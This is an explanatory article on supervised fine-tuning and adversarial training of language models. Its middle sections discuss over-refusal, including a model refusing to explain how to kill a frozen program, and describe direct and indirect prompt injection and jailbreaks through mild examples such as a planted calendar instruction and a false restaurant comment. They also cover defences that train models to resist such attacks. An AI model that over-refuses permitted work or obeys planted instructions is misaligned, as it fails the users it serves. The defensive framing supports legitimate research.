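# Supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training of language models after pretraining

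## From pretrained model to released model

Post-training covers all the training a language model receives between pretraining, the long first phase, and release. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and adversarial training are two post-training methods for changing how the model behaves. In SFT, developers collect inputs with the answers they want and train the model to reproduce those answers. In adversarial training, they pick inputs on which the model is likely to go wrong, such as a misleading request or a web page with a planted instruction, and train it to behave as intended on them.

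A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. During pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. Training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own right answers; Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call this self-supervised learning. To write text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

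Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a question about the capital of France: a base model might continue by asking for the capital of Germany, then of Italy. This is a reasonable prediction, since questions often appear in lists. Lambert also gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from 2024, an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then drifted into the governor of Florida, an executive order and notes on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. The base model already had the knowledge but had not been trained to answer questions. In one of Lambert's exercises, SFT changes OLMo 2 1B, a newer and much smaller model from 2025, in the same way. Before SFT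 it rambles and repeats the prompt, and after a few hundred training steps it gives short answers that end where they should.

### The order of post-training

SFT works from demonstrations. A demonstration is one input $x$ paired with the answer $y$ that the model should imitate, and either a person or another model may have written it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, define the objective as making the recorded answers as probable as possible, given their inputs. Written out token by token for a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ demonstrations, training minimises

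$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the pretraining objective again, applied to the tokens of the answers.

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same input, where a person or a model has marked one answer as better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the recorded pairs directly. An older method first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer a judge would prefer, then uses its scores for reinforcement learning.

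In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes the answers itself. A scoring rule $r$ gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The scoring rule may be a reward model or a program that checks whether a sum is right. The important difference from the SFT formula is where $y$ comes from. This form of RL is on-policy because it learns from answers the current model has just produced, while SFT is off-policy because it learns from recorded answers.

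SFT normally comes first, followed by preference optimisation, RL or both, an order that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022. SFT comes first because RL can only strengthen something the model already does at least occasionally. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling tools) whose queries were all malformed. Every attempt failed the format check and earned the same reward, so RL had no differences in reward to learn from. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, so RL could begin to reinforce the ones that passed.

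The later stages vary a good deal. For reasoning and agent work, developers often skip preference optimisation entirely, according to *What Broke & Why*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely go through the pipeline only once, because developers keep updating the preference data, reward models and safety policies. DeepSeek alternated between SFT and RL to train R1, released in January 2025. Lambert writes that it began with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, then ran RL on reasoning problems. It then applied SFT again, on about 800,000 samples filtered largely from the RL model's own output, and finished with more RL. For several 2026 models, developers instead start with a shared SFT stage, train separate specialists for different domains, each with its own SFT and RL, and then train one final model to match them all. Kimi K3 used nine specialists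 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra more than ten.

Post-training long used much less compute than pretraining. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the compute used to pretrain the underlying model, and says that the share has grown quickly since.

Developers can include adversarial inputs at any of these stages, among the demonstrations, preference pairs or RL tasks.

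### How the model learns, and from which inputs

The terms "supervised" and "adversarial" come from separate lines of work. SFT is closely related to behaviour cloning, in which a system copies an expert's recorded actions without any reward. Jiang and colleagues cite Pomerleau's 1991 work, in which a neural network learned to steer a vehicle from a human driver's example. Around 2021, researchers rewrote many separate language tasks as written instructions and fine-tuned single models on all of them, so SFT is also called instruction tuning. Adversarial training developed with image classifiers. In 2013, researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture, and they soon began adding such altered pictures, correctly labelled, to the training data.

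"Supervised" describes how a model learns, which is by imitation, and "adversarial" describes which inputs it learns from. A developer chooses both the learning method and the inputs, and can combine them in any way. The table shows the combinations for an assistant that answers questions and reads email.

| | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary inputs** | A question, with a written answer to copy | A maths problem; the model's own answer scores if the result is right |
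| **Adversarial inputs** | An email with a planted instruction, with a written answer that does only what the user asked | The same email; the model's own answer scores if it does the user's task and leaves the planted instruction alone |

Developers have used both of the combinations in the lower cells. StruQ, a defence against planted instructions, fine-tunes a model to keep a reserved instruction channel separate from free-form data. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it uses RL to make its Claude models resist such attacks. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief describing training that rewards a model for ignoring malicious instructions. Preference optimisation falls between the columns because the model usually learns from recorded answers, as in imitation, but also learns which answers to avoid.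 It also works with adversarial inputs. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SecAlign as training a model to prefer answers that ignore injected text.

If a model trained by RL on attacks is more robust than one trained by SFT on ordinary questions, we can't tell whether the reward or the attacks made the difference, because the models differ in both training method and data.

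### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial input is one chosen or built because it is likely to make a model misbehave. Searching for such inputs is called red-teaming, and both people and programs can do it. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. The company now uses GPT-Red in training its products.

A jailbreak is an input meant to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to withhold. For example, if a model refuses to reproduce the lyrics of a copyrighted song, a user might ask for them as lines in a play.

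A prompt injection is an attempt to make the model follow instructions that lack authority. In a direct injection, the user types those instructions. For example, a cooking app's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may limit the model to recipes, and a user may tell it to ignore that limit and help with a crossword. The request is harmless, and another app might allow it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes direct injections, which ask for something permissible that conflicts with higher-priority instructions, from jailbreaks, which ask for something the model should refuse in any setting. A model can therefore resist jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to direct injection. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) makes the same distinction.

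Other sources use these terms more loosely. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes a jailbreak as one kind of direct attack and says it may work by overriding the system prompt. He et al. use "prompt injection" to mean only the indirect kind. A success rate for "prompt injection" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who supplied the text.

In an indirect injection, a third party puts an instruction in material that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise today's appointments, and one calendar entry, written by an outsider, tells the assistant to reply only in rhyme. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch of authority, since a web page's author may decide what the page contains but has no right to redefine the user's task.

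Planted text can also attack an assistant by giving it false information. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table for the time given in a colleague's email, and a comment on the restaurant's page falsely states that the colleague has moved the dinner to nine. The comment is an attack even though it gives no instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) defines indirect injection as planted content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to make. The choice of definition affects how effective a defence appears. In the paper's 90 test cases, a defence that detects and removes injected text cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's objective to 2.4%, but attacks on what the agent observed and on its record of the task still succeeded 9.5% and 12.1% of the time.

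These attacks are possible because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the email as one sequence of tokens. As *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out, the model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. SFT adds to the problem by training the model to follow instructions in its input.

### Why refusing is enough in one case only

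The basic measure of an attack is its success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which it achieves its goal. If the calendar entry produces the rhyme in 5 of 100 trials, the ASR is 5%. The ASR has to be reported with the number of attempts, because an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. It also matters whether the attack is static (fixed in advance) or adaptive (revised by the attacker based on how the model under test responds).

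A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so evaluators also report benign utility, which is how well the model does ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking it. If it summarises the calendar correctly on 90 of 100 days without an attack, its benign utility on that task is 90%. The corresponding fault is over-refusal, in which a model refuses or abandons legitimate requests. For example, it might decline to explain how to kill a frozen program because the request contains the word "kill".

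A refusal is often a sufficient response to a jailbreak, because the user asked for something the model should withhold and there is no legitimate task to complete. Over-refusal can still harm other users whose innocent requests resemble the attack.

If an assistant spots an indirect injection and stops, it fails the user, who still needs the appointments they asked for. He and colleagues therefore require three things of a defence: the agent must not carry out the injected task, it must complete the user's task while under attack, and it must work about as well as before on clean inputs. An attacker may even want the agent to refuse, and *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies injected text designed to make an agent turn down legitimate work.

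A small test in *CT0* (2026) shows that ASR can be misleading by itself. With no protection, an agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks, and attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 attacked runs. One guard model cut successful attacks to 4 of 64, but the agent then completed only 13 of the 32 ordinary tasks. A fixed text filter stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without the filter. The loss was avoidable, since with another guard, attackers succeeded in only 2 of 64 runs and the agent still completed 22 of the 32 ordinary tasks. The test used only two fixed attacks, so it doesn't show how any of these guards would fare against an attacker who adapts.

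The two attacks therefore require different training targets. A demonstration for a jailbreak can pair the request with a polite refusal, but one for an indirect injection has to pair the contaminated calendar with the summary the user wanted, written as though the planted line were not there. Similarly, a reward based only on whether the attack failed would give the full score to an agent that abandons the user's task. He et al. reward their model only when it both resists the injection and finishes the task.

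## Collecting and writing example answers

To build a set of demonstrations, developers gather prompts, decide what a good answer to each one looks like, have people or models write the answers, check them, and adjust each topic's share of the set. The model trained on these answers will imitate any mistakes left in them.

Prompts from real users show what people ask for, but a company needs a working product to collect them and permission to train on them. Paid writers can produce prompts before a product exists. Public datasets cost little, though many come from research on tasks that are easy to grade, such as sorting tweets by mood. Models can write prompts on any subject, but they repeat themselves unless developers keep varying the instructions.

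### InstructGPT

OpenAI built InstructGPT from its base model GPT-3 in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors for the project through Upwork and Scale AI. Applicants took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked models' answers and wrote their own answers to delicate requests. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgments and a score of 6 out of 7 for the writing. Those hired worked from written instructions and could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room. Of the 19 who later answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned these contractors' idea of a good answer, which the researchers had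 shaped through their instructions.

At first, customers rarely sent GPT-3 instructions, so the contractors wrote the early prompts themselves. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were an instruction with several worked examples, and some were based on uses described by people on OpenAI's waiting list. OpenAI trained an early model on these prompts, offered it to customers through a web page, and collected the prompts they entered there after notifying them. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one customer, and filtered out personal information.

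The final training set had 12,725 demonstrations, 11,295 of them on contractors' prompts and 1,430 on customers' prompts. Contractors wrote all the answers. The total overstates the variety, because the researchers made several demonstrations from the same instruction by swapping its worked examples. Answers were generally short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 88 for the customers'.

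The team trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first epoch, which usually means that a model is memorising its training data and training should stop. But later versions scored better with both human raters and the reward model, so the team kept training and used the reward model's scores to choose the final version. Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts one contractor's exact wording, but most questions have many good answers.

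Raters most preferred the model further trained with RL, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and plain GPT-3. The largest RL model won 73.4% of its comparisons with the SFT model. This comparison doesn't cleanly test reward against imitation, because the RL model also benefited from contractors' rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts.

### One demonstration, from guideline to answer

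OpenAI's instructions called for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each term. A helpful answer, for example, addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly, and doesn't ramble. The contractors put helpfulness first when producing training data. In the rules for judging the final models, truthfulness and harmlessness usually outranked helpfulness, unless an answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. For borderline cases, raters had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

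Suppose a user is clearing out a late relative's cleaning cupboard and asks which of the products would make poisonous gas if mixed. A writer following these rules would start with what the person probably wants. Someone planning harm could send the same words, but they fit a person trying to avoid an accident much better, and the warning labels on the bottles give the same information. A refusal would therefore be unhelpful and protect nobody. The writer would leave out details that have no use for safety, such as quantities, and check the chemistry. The finished answer might read:

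> Keep bleach away from anything containing ammonia, which includes some glass cleaners, and from acids such as vinegar and many limescale removers. Either mixture gives off toxic gas. Leave everything in its original bottle, don't pour leftovers together, and take what you don't want to a hazardous waste site. If you notice a sharp smell after using two products, get into fresh air and call a poison helpline.

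Another writer might leave out the list of combinations because it seems risky. Their answer would tell the user never to mix bleach with anything but water, to keep each product in its own bottle, and to read the labels before throwing anything away. This advice is easier to remember and gives less help to anyone with bad intentions. But it doesn't answer the question, and the user may not realise that a glass cleaner can contain ammonia. A reviewer could reasonably prefer either answer, depending on whether they consider household chemicals high-stakes. InstructGPT's contractors, who had all passed the same screening, agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons.

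A reviewer who spots such a split can pick one answer, but it's better to add a rule to the guidelines, for example that answers should name common household hazards and omit quantities. Without a rule, the model trains on both kinds of answer and tends to handle similar questions inconsistently.

### Quality and quantity

OpenAI's researchers found early evidence that a small set of examples can produce a better model than a large one. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, and compared the results with their SFT model, which was trained on 12,725 demonstrations. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, and the T0 model won 26.8%. Public collections lean towards classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of OpenAI's customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made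 up about 57%.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on just 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves, and sampled 50 from a research dataset. They kept the prompts varied and the answers uniform in style. Across 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and Google Bard's 58% of the time. LIMA also beat a model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. Zhou and colleagues argued that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

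"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested how the quality, variety and number of training examples affect a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, using ChatGPT to grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the training answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. Enlarging the training set up to 16 times didn't improve the grades, but the extra examples all came from Stack Exchange, so the test gives little evidence about whether adding new kinds of task would help. In another experiment, adding 30 example conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%.

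Judges can prefer an answer for its style even when it is wrong. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 school maths problems. On maths questions, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers more often, although many were incorrect.

More data also helped when developers measured skills directly. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a training set of 939,344 demonstrations from the Allen Institute for AI. When the team trained on fractions of the set, average scores rose with the amount of data, up to the full set, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell. Removing only the maths data cut the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76.2 to 64.1. So about a thousand good examples can teach a strong base model to answer like an assistant, but they won't improve its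 maths much.

Selection still matters in large sets. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) cites Magpie, in which 300,000 examples selected from 4 million model-written ones matched much larger mixes. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron collection is much larger, with more than 40 million examples for several stages of post-training.

### When models write the answers

Meta stopped collecting handwritten demonstrations for Llama 2 after 27,540. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that answers sampled from the fine-tuned model were often as good as the ones annotators wrote, so Meta moved more of the annotators' effort to comparing answers.

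For Llama 3 a year later, models wrote most of the demonstrations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes rejection sampling, in which the current model typically wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt collected from annotators, and a reward model picked the best one to use as the demonstration. Meta repeated the process over six rounds, using the best models from earlier rounds to write data for the next. Of the multilingual data, 2.4% came from human annotators, 44.2% from existing language datasets, 18.8% from rejection sampling and 34.6% from translated reasoning problems.

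Code was easier to check. Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, about a million of them with feedback from running the code. For these, the model wrote a programming problem based on a random code snippet, then a solution and tests. If the solution failed, Meta gave the model the error and had it try again, keeping only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but later corrected. The checks were needed because training the largest model on its own unchecked output didn't help and sometimes made it worse.

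Tülu 3's developers kept existing answers if a person or a leading model had written them, and had GPT-4o replace most of the rest. To keep new prompts varied, they asked models to write from the viewpoint of about 250,000 invented personas, such as a machine learning researcher with a coding problem. Two collections that people wrote for chat, No Robots and OpenAssistant, supplied 16,632 prompts, less than 2% of the total.

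*Olmo 3* (2025) describes, source by source, the Allen Institute's next recipe, which relies even more on models. For the version that reasons before answering, Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote most of the maths and code solutions, and DeepSeek R1 wrote the chat and safety answers. For the version that answers directly, the team replaced old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1.

Open models from 2026 continue in this direction. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the Olmo 3 reasoning set with more examples of tool use. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the company Writer whose post-training data is fully synthetic. People wrote none of the answers, though the company's subject experts supplied some of the tasks. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) combines public datasets with 116,600 synthetic examples aimed at the weak points of a small model meant to run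 on users' own devices. *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on a model for European Portuguese, lists synthetic, manually curated and public data together. The exact share of human answers in mixes like these is hard to give because the public datasets contain both human and model answers.

| Model | Year | Demonstrations | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 12,725 | Contractors |
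| LIMA | 2023 | 1,000 | Mostly forum users, wikiHow contributors and the researchers |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | 939,344 | Mostly models, some people |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2025 | 2,268,468 | Mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2025 | 2,152,112 | Mostly models |
| Olmo Hybrid Think | 2026 | 2,932,239 | As Olmo 3 Think, with more tool use |
| Olmo Hybrid Instruct | 2026 | 2,153,716 | Mostly models |

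Developers began using models to write example answers partly because writing them by hand takes so much effort. Zhou and colleagues, who wrote some of LIMA's answers themselves, called the work laborious and hard to scale. Some examples are also too long for people to produce practically. Olmo Hybrid's reasoning examples contain about ten times as many tokens each as its ordinary ones, and few people would write out thousands of words of working for a single maths problem. Meta found it impractical to have annotators read very long documents, so it used earlier Llama 3 models to write the examples based on them. Models can also produce many attempts at the same problem, which is useful when a program can pick out the correct ones.

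People still write the guidelines, supply many of the prompts, and judge which answers are better. Llama 3's annotators could also edit the better of two answers, and the edited version ranked above both. The developer has to supply some answers, such as what the model should say about itself. Tülu 3 used handwritten answers to 24 such prompts and repeated each prompt and answer ten times in the data.

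### Checking and balancing the set

Answers written by a model carry over its habits. In early rounds of work on Llama 3, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the data, and used rules to remove or rebalance them. Olmo 3's developers filtered out answers that named other AI companies or gave another model's cutoff date. Because several of the models they used came from China, they also removed reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or showed signs of Chinese political values.

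A student model can also stop benefiting from a teacher's answers. Olmo 3's developers took a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 70.3 on their tests after SFT and trained it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2. Its average fell to 64.5. The developers suspect that the new answers were weaker than those it had already learned from. Preference optimisation with the same answers, which trained the model to prefer them to those of a much weaker model, raised its average to 72.9.

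Developers automate most of the checking. The company Writer passed each Palmyra record through rules on length, repetition and failed tool calls, then a model that checked whether the task had succeeded, then two more models that marked it to be kept, rewritten or removed. Strict checks can remove useful hard examples. When Meta kept only Llama 3 code answers with perfect marks, benchmark scores dropped because most of the rejected examples were hard problems. Meta then revised answers to the hardest problems until they passed. Developers also look for training prompts that overlap with test questions, because the overlap would inflate test scores. Tülu 3's team removed 11.3% of one maths dataset for this reason.

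To balance topics, Meta trained a small model to label each example by subject, then repeated some high-quality sources and cut back others. General English made up about 53% of the resulting Llama 3 mix, reasoning and tools 21%, and code 15%. MNN-Pocket's developers set quotas using 1,511 narrow categories. Olmo 3's developers instead tested each category by training a model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then training others on the same examples plus up to 100,000 from one further category. Adding prompts with precise instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs, raised the score on a test of following such instructions from 35.7 to 70.4. Adding real user chats raised a conversation score from 19.0 to 38.5. Almost every category helped on some test, so the final mix has some of each.

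### Safety demonstrations and harmless requests

InstructGPT's training set had few demonstrations about safety, and only 0.9% of its prompts had sensitive content. Because the contractors prioritized helpfulness, the model usually followed harmful instructions.

LIMA's training data included 13 safety demonstrations, in which the writers refused all or part of a malicious request and explained why. The model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. For example, it refused to give out a celebrity's address, but recommended a sedative to a user who wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog. It did worst when the user only implied the harmful purpose.

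Later recipes use far more safety data. Tülu 3 used 110,983 safety prompts, about 12% of its fine-tuning set. When the developers removed them, the average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7 and most other scores barely moved, so they concluded that safety data is largely independent of the rest of the data. In the Olmo 3 experiments, however, adding safety data to a 100,000-example mix for the direct-answering model cut a coding score from 23.2 to 14.0. That test used a small mix and an older model, so the loss may be smaller in a full-sized set, where safety prompts make up about 5%.

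Developers can sometimes find safety demonstrations in existing data. AMALIA's team ran a classifier over an existing dataset and kept the unsafe or controversial prompts that had safe answers. The quality of such examples can matter more than their number. *DataRx* (2026) describes fine-tuning three older chat models on school maths mixed with safety examples from different datasets. A few examples from the Aegis dataset sharply reduced the success rate of attacks, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With BeaverTails, safety got worse as the share of safety examples grew. The suggested explanations are noisy answers in BeaverTails and too narrow a range of risks in the Aegis sample, though the experiment doesn't separate these from other causes.

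Example refusals should also be accompanied by helpful answers to harmless requests that look similar. Otherwise the model can learn to over-refuse, turning down safe requests because they contain a particular word or sentence pattern. The cleaning-cupboard demonstration, for example, pairs the words "poisonous gas" with a useful answer. Tülu 3's developers found that such contrasting prompts helped stop their models refusing safe requests. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that harmless examples make up about 71% of the 28,437 pairs in the later preference data for Tucano 2, a Portuguese model.

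Training examples may teach a model to refuse requests because of a pattern unrelated to danger. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a multilingual safety set in which nearly all the short requests, such as those beginning with "Write" or "Explain", were paired with refusals. A model trained on that set alone could learn to refuse short requests in general. The researchers therefore used Gemma 4 31B to rewrite short prompts from a safety dataset as harmless ones, keeping the sentence pattern and, where it sounded natural, the sensitive wording.

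## Training on the example answers

Training software converts each demonstration into tokens, computes the probability the model assigns to the recorded answer, and adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters) to raise that probability. It repeats this batch by batch until it has gone through the data once or a few times.

### From a conversation to a loss

First, a small program called the chat template writes each conversation as one continuous text. Lambert describes three usual roles: the system prompt, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. The template puts a special token before each message to show whose it is and another after it to show where it ends. When people later use the model, the software ends the text with the token that opens an assistant message, and the model writes from there until it produces the end token. Templates differ between model families,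 so a model may do badly if the software running it uses a different template from the one used in training.

A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens. Suppose that a demonstration asks for the capital of Australia, and that the recorded answer is three tokens long: "Canberra", a full stop and the end marker. The question goes through the model together with the answer, but the software leaves the question's tokens out of the loss. This is prompt masking. Xiao and Zhu explain it by splitting the log-probability of the whole text into two parts:

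$$\log \pi_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The first part would train the model to predict what users ask, so the software sets it to zero. The second part is the probability of the answer given the question, and it supplies the loss for the demonstration:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each answer token adds minus the logarithm of its probability, given the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. A certain token adds nothing, and an improbable one adds a lot. Software usually reports the mean per answer token, as in this example:

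| Answer token | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Full stop | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| End marker | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| **Mean** | | **0.84** | | **0.39** |

The full stop has the largest loss because the model was likely to continue the sentence, perhaps with a comma and some history. Much of what it learns here is to stop after the name. The probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the three probabilities, rises from 0.08 to about 0.32.

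To get from the first set of probabilities to the second, the software computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. An optimiser, usually AdamW, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments, and the batch size is the number of demonstrations the software averages over before each update.

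Xiao and Zhu show that when a conversation contains several replies, one pass through the model can compute the loss for all of them, with only the user's messages masked. The other common choice, according to Lambert, is to compute the loss on only the last reply and treat the earlier ones as context. That is safer if the earlier replies contain mistakes the model shouldn't copy.

### What the loss leaves out

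Before training, the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.5. The remaining 0.5 might have gone to "The", as the start of "The capital is Canberra", or to "Sydney". The loss on that token is 0.69 either way, because the formula contains only the probability of the recorded token, so it penalizes a harmless change of wording as much as a factual error. Methods that score whole answers can score the two differently, provided that the scorer can distinguish them.

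The loss also covers only situations that occur in the demonstrations. During training, the software supplies the recorded earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something else. In use, the model has to continue from its own text. If it has just written "Sydney", it needs to notice and correct the error, but this demonstration gives it no practice at doing so. The problem grows with length, since one wrong line in a long calculation can put the model in a situation that no demonstration covers. Developers can add examples that contain an error and its correction, as some of Meta's coding dialogues for Llama 3 did, but the new model may make different errors. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, point out that on-policy training avoids this mismatch, but that demonstrations can show the model methods it would rarely try by itself.

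### Full updates and LoRA

A full update changes every weight in the model, so the software has to store a gradient and the optimiser's running averages for each one, often at higher precision than the weight itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that training this way usually takes about ten times as many accelerator chips as running the same model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to each weight matrix $W$:

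$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank $r$ of 64, $B$ is 4,096 by 64 and $A$ is 64 by 4,096, so together they hold about 524,000 numbers, about 3% as many as $W$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unchanged model. The constant $\alpha$, commonly 32, scales the addition. LoRA saves memory in training and also lets one server keep a single copy of a large model and many small sets of added matrices, for example one per customer.

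Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, compared LoRA with full updates on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate for each condition. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full updates did. It fell behind when the dataset exceeded the capacity of the added matrices, and large batches hurt it more than they hurt full updates. Adding the matrices only to the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, worked worse than adding them to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, even with about the same number of added parameters. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these results, estimates that LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of a full update.

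Full updates had a small advantage over LoRA in the largest recent set of tests. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on data from four customers of their company, Baseten. In all 72 matched comparisons, the full update did at least as well as LoRA on validation loss, the loss on demonstrations held out of training, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of the full update's improvement. When a judge graded the two 8-billion-parameter models on the customers' tasks, LoRA did as well or better. Raising LoRA's rank helped up to about 64. Going to 128 roughly doubled the trained parameters but changed the loss by less than 0.001.

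LoRA is sensitive to its learning rate. Its best rate was about 10 times the best rate for full updates in Thinking Machines Lab's experiments and about 33 times in Baseten's. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), full updates beat LoRA by 84.6% to 82.6% at sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, with each method's rate fixed in advance. Both rates turned out to be four times too high. This lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and that of full updates by only 0.2, so at least part of LoRA's deficit may come from the choice of learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that plain LoRA and its proposed improvements perform similarly once each has a well-tuned rate.

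### Learning rate, epochs and batch size

The typical values below come from Lambert's examples and the Baseten tests.

| Setting | Typical value | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, full update | $1\times10^{-5}$ to $8\times10^{-5}$ | The model still rambles after hundreds of steps | Validation loss falls, then climbs; answers never end, or have the right format and no sense |
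| Learning rate, LoRA | About $1\times10^{-3}$ | As above | As above |
| Epochs | 1 or 2 | Validation loss is still falling at the end | Validation loss rises; the model follows other instructions less well |
| Batch size | 8 to 64 for one narrow task, 256 for a general assistant | Training needs many more updates | Loss ends higher, because the model gets fewer updates |

SFT uses a lower learning rate than pretraining because the model is already good and the dataset is small, so large steps could do more harm than good. OLMo 2's learning rate peaked at $3\times10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1\times10^{-5}$ in SFT. Olmo 3's SFT learning rate was higher, between $5\times10^{-5}$ and $8\times10^{-5}$. Lambert attributes the increase partly to packing, which fits several examples into each training sequence. Each update then averages over more text, which makes the gradient less noisy and larger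 steps safer.

Most teams raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training and lower it towards the end. O'Neill and colleagues tested whether lowering it helps, using LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model. At their recommended rate, lowering it over the run gave a better result than keeping it constant in all six comparisons. At three times that rate, the runs with a constant rate became unstable and ended with a loss far above their lowest. A constant rate was clearly better only at a tenth of the recommended value, where the model was learning too slowly. Larger models became unstable first. At the highest rate tested, Llama 3.1 8B did not improve on its starting loss in 16 runs.

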